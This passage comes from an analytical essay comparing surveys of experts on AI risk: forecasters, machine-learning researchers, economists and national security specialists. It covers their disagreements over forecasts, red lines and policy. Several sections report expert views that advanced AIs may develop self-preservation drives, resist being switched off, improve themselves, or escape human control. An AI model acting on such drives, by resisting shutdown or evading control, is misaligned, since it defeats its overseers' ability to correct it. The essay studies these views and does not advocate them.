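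None of these studies was designed to measure support for restrictions. Even the panel's question about governments restricting a release was about whether they would, not whether they should. But some of the 2023 cruxes were policies, so the answers give an indirect view of what each camp expected from those policies.

| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
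|---|---|---|
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 18% / 28% | 0.10% / 0.14% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

These are medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the figures also combine a policy's effect with what its adoption would reveal about AI, since strict rules might pass only because AI had become alarming.

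With that caution, both camps forecast roughly a third less risk if the 12 policies pass. In terms of the earlier formula, they have a similar r but a very different p, so the policies would remove about ten percentage points of risk in the concerned camp's forecast and 0.04 in the sceptics'. On the pause they seem to differ about both, since the concerned camp's risk falls by more than half and the sceptics' by a tenth. Required testing would not change the median forecast in either camp, although specialists in other surveys support testing almost unanimously. Evidently, people can think a safeguard is right without expecting that requiring it by law would make extinction less likely.

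A gap this large could produce a policy dispute even among people who share the same values. If a restriction removes 30% of the risk and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the restriction's expected benefit is 6 for someone who puts the risk at 20% and 0.036 for someone who puts it at 0.12%. If both weigh only expected gains and losses, they will disagree about the restriction whenever the losses it causes fall between those figures. Eight weeks of debate in 2023 achieved little, so more debate is unlikely to help much.

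It is less certain that the participants reasoned this way. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, writing that both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

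## Company researchers, academics, economists and security specialists compared

The forecasting studies brought together people with opposing views and asked what would change their minds. Four other studies compared people by what they know and where they work, and found differences between professions. But people choose their profession and whether to answer a survey, so it is hard to tell what causes the differences.

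### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automated research, emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others were doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field attended. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth worked in AI safety.

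Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers to several statements were correlated, and Field described two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

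Respondents' outlooks correlated with how soon they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. A continuous range of opinion would produce the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't prove that experts form two camps.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
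| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry respondents gave similar answers, while safety researchers' answers differed from both. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14 people.

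In the results section, 77% of respondents agreed with the last statement (the abstract says 78%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. An AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The 63% whom Field counted as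 unfamiliar include people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more.

The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with these terms. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of respondents who knew that term agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But cause and effect could run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary.

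A person's job could also explain both why they are worried and why they know a technical term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey includes ten safety researchers, who all know the term and are all worried. It also includes 90 other people, 20 of whom know the term, and half of them are worried whether or not they know it. Of the 30 people who know the term, 20 are worried (67%). Of the 70 who don't, 35 are worried (50%). Knowing the term seems to raise concern by 17 percentage points, although it makes no difference outside the safety group. Field's sample is at risk of this problem because most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship.

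One part of the survey was an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: three warnings about technology and, for comparison, a news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the effect was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading also gives people little knowledge of a field. The eight-week collaboration of 2023 is a stronger test of the hypothesis. Its sceptics barely changed their forecasts, though the organisers had picked them for their scepticism.

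Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of Field's respondents (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, far more than knew the term for the argument that they would. The worried respondents also knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that they may worry because they don't understand how current systems work. The correlation supports that claim about as well as it supports Field's.

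### Company and academic researchers on automated research

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, which allows a closer comparison of workplaces. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Three worked at other technology companies and two at nonprofits. Field's team found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and deliberately looked for people with contrary views.

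The main subject was AI that does AI research, and whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last did. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

The participants disagreed about how difficult it would be to automate research. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path in which models would get better at programming, take on longer tasks and eventually run whole research projects. Academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a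 doctoral student.

Those doubts date from 2025 and may not apply to current models. Anthropic staff who commented on the July 2026 statement were already describing the kind of progress that company researchers had predicted, but their comments don't show that this progress will become explosive.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with such models, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, a rule about releases would not cover the models that matter most, and any restriction would have to apply inside the company.

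### Three objections to red lines

Participants were split on restricting automated research with a red line, and even supporters saw problems with the idea.

One problem is that restrictions are hard to specify. One forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the further it is from the risk people are worried about. For example, a ban on "autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to test, while a limit on a benchmark score is easy to test, but a model could exceed it harmlessly or stay below it and still be dangerous.

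Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. Programmers have long used software to improve other software, so it is unclear where ordinary tools end and self-improvement begins. A company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control.

The third objection is about timing and competition. A red line may be drawn so early that it stops useful work, or so late that it is useless. One company researcher expected any threshold set in 2025 to look silly in hindsight, because AI might cross it without much happening. This objection is strongest against a red line that triggers a complete halt. Drawing the line too early would do much less harm if crossing it led to an outside inspection instead.

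Nearly all participants favoured some form of transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and giving outsiders a better view of how companies use their unreleased models. Only five participants clearly said they preferred transparency instead of red lines, though others may have wanted both.

Reporting appeals to people who are unsure how AI will develop, because a government can respond to what it learns instead of fixing a limit in advance. But it only postpones the problem of specification, because officials still have to decide whether what a report reveals is alarming enough to stop the work. They also have to check that the report is true, which brings back part of the problem of enforcement.

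The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them. Field identified the themes alone, the team did not choose participants at random, and a language model classified each person's position on red lines from the transcript.

### Why company researchers and academics might differ

Participants offered four explanations for the divide. One is that company researchers see progress every day, often before the public does. One former employee recalled that colleagues had argued progress would stall, and said those arguments had "just turned out to be false".

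The groups also have different incentives. Sceptical participants said companies exaggerate what their models can do because they depend on investors. One company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

Professional norms may reinforce this. Academics described a culture in which reviewers reward criticism and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company managers, by contrast, encourage such conversations. The companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, some of whom leave universities to join them.

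Outsiders have a reason to trust company researchers more than academics only if the divide comes from the evidence company researchers see every day. In that case, academics who got the same access should come to agree with them. If incentives cause the divide, company researchers should change their minds after they leave. If selection causes it, new employees should hold these views before their first day. The four former company researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the matter. Interviews at a single moment can't test these predictions, but a study that followed the same researchers from one job to the next could test them all.

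"Industry" is also too broad a category. In Field's earlier survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated. That survey counted anyone doing machine learning in industry, while the interviews singled out staff at five leading developers. An engineer who builds recommendation software for a shop may have little in common with someone training a new version of Claude.

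### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the US economy under each scenario. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

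The median economist expected annual economic growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. The median AI specialist expected 3.0%, or 5.3% if progress was rapid. The AI specialists therefore expected rapid progress to raise growth more, but Karger and colleagues found that the differences between professions were small compared with those within each one.

They then asked whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about economics. To find out, they used a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts among its sources.

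| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |
| B | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3.2% |

A and B disagree only about how capable AI will become, and their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points. A and C agree about AI but disagree about the economy, and their forecasts differ by 1.1 points. The real calculation also includes each person's uncertainty, because an economist who expects 2.5% growth knows it could be 1% or 4%. The results for growth in the five years to 2030 were as follows.

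| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

The question of how capable AI will become accounts for about 5% of the total spread, and nearly all of that 5% reflects individual economists' own uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham, who argued the opposite in 2025, saying that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics".

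Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because most of them expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point of growth. They pointed to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they call AI a normal technology. Disagreement about progress could matter far more to forecasts of extinction risk, which might depend more on AI's abilities, so the result can't be applied to disputes about catastrophe.

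The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two economists could read the same scenario, imagine different machines, and so give different growth forecasts. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement about which of those two is coming. Neither problem is likely to reverse the result. Participants' written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios in similar ways, and economists' median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

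### Similar forecasts, different policies

Karger and colleagues asked about six economic policies, none of which would restrict the release of a model. Economists most often supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation (72%), and 69% of AI specialists supported it too. Far fewer economists supported a universal basic income (37%) or a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one (14%).

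The public's forecasts for growth and employment were close to the economists', yet 57% of the public supported the job guarantee, four times the economists' share. Economists didn't base their policy preferences only on their forecasts either. Few supported the job guarantee, although they expected it to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other policies. But 62% supported more generous unemployment insurance, although the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force. Some economists valued it for keeping society stable.

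The policy closest to a measure for slowing AI was a tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, with the proceeds going to consumers. Support was 31% among economists, 42% among AI specialists and 55% among the public. These figures are weak evidence of support for slowing AI, because people could favor the tax because they want the payments.

### National security professionals

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed security specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people from its professional networks and from participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. But 93% had also dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample may represent security officials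 who specialise in AI better than it represents the profession as a whole. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, paid for the survey and helped with it. The think tank says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The funding is a reason to compare the headlines with the data, though it doesn't make the answers false.

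Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and said how high a chance society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The main headline of the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), was that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

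That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. For nine of the 34, the estimate and the limit fell in the same range. These nine could include someone who put the risk at 1.5% and would accept 4%, because both figures lie between 1% and 5%. The other 25 clearly thought the risk exceeded what society should accept. Many other respondents would not name a limit, and 24% said they were too uncertain to do so.

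The press release also states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The median can be 33% even if no respondent expects the event to happen.

When asked to weigh fast development against safety, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a difference of about three people between the last two groups. Only 12% gave safety strong priority, and the survey did not ask about a pause or a ban. A respondent could find the risk intolerable and still oppose slowing down, perhaps for fear of a rival. Respondents most often ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats (72%).

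Respondents were far more united on red lines than the AI researchers Field's team interviewed. Almost all (96%) wanted only humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Even the least popular red line, on mass surveillance, had 52% support. The two results are compatible because the red lines are different, and nobody has a test for self-improvement as clear as asking whether a human gave the order to launch, which can be answered at least in principle.

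Support for a measure again differed from confidence that it would work. Arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons had 61% support, but when respondents rated ways to reduce catastrophic risk, testing ranked first and international coordination last, with 44% considering it effective. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that some respondents doubted whether anyone could design or enforce such agreements.

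The answers about biological weapons suggest that people's views depend partly on their discipline. Of the 25 specialists who answered the survey's questions on this topic, 70% thought AI was already making such weapons meaningfully easier to develop or would do so within three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by this result. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. People who have struggled to grow a virus may give more weight to the practical difficulty than those who have studied how determined attackers can be. However, Hopkins was comparing the survey with her own conversations, and nobody put the same question to both groups.

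### Discipline, workplace and self-selection

All four studies relied on people who agreed to take part.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's survey | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues' interviews | 182 | 25 | 14% |
| Karger and colleagues (economists and AI specialists) | 4,866 | 147, of whom they kept 121 | 3% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 350 | 111 | 32% |

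The think tank's survey had the highest response rate but not the most representative sample, because it drew on people the think tank already knew and their contacts, who were more likely both to reply and to share its interests. Karger and colleagues had the lowest response rate, but they compared the economists who took part with all those they had invited. The participants were less experienced and more often European, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, which made little difference to the main results. This weighting corrects for experience and geography but not for differences in opinion, because the opinions of the people who didn't reply are unknown.

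Self-selection into jobs is harder to correct. The widest gap in Field's survey was between safety researchers and everyone else, and people often enter AI safety because they are already worried. Their training may then increase the worry, but comparing them with other researchers can't show by how much. Comparisons between company and university researchers have the same problem, though what people see at work is a more plausible cause of the difference there, since company staff see models that academics can't.

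The evidence that a person's discipline separately influences their views comes mostly from the economists. Their written reasons drew on subjects they had studied, such as how long factories took to adopt electricity, and they expected less growth from the same AI systems than AI specialists did. But Karger and colleagues asked every group identical questions and found more disagreement within professions than between them. A person's profession is therefore a poor guide to their forecast. The gap between economists and the public over the job guarantee also shows that people's forecasts can tell us little about which policies they support.
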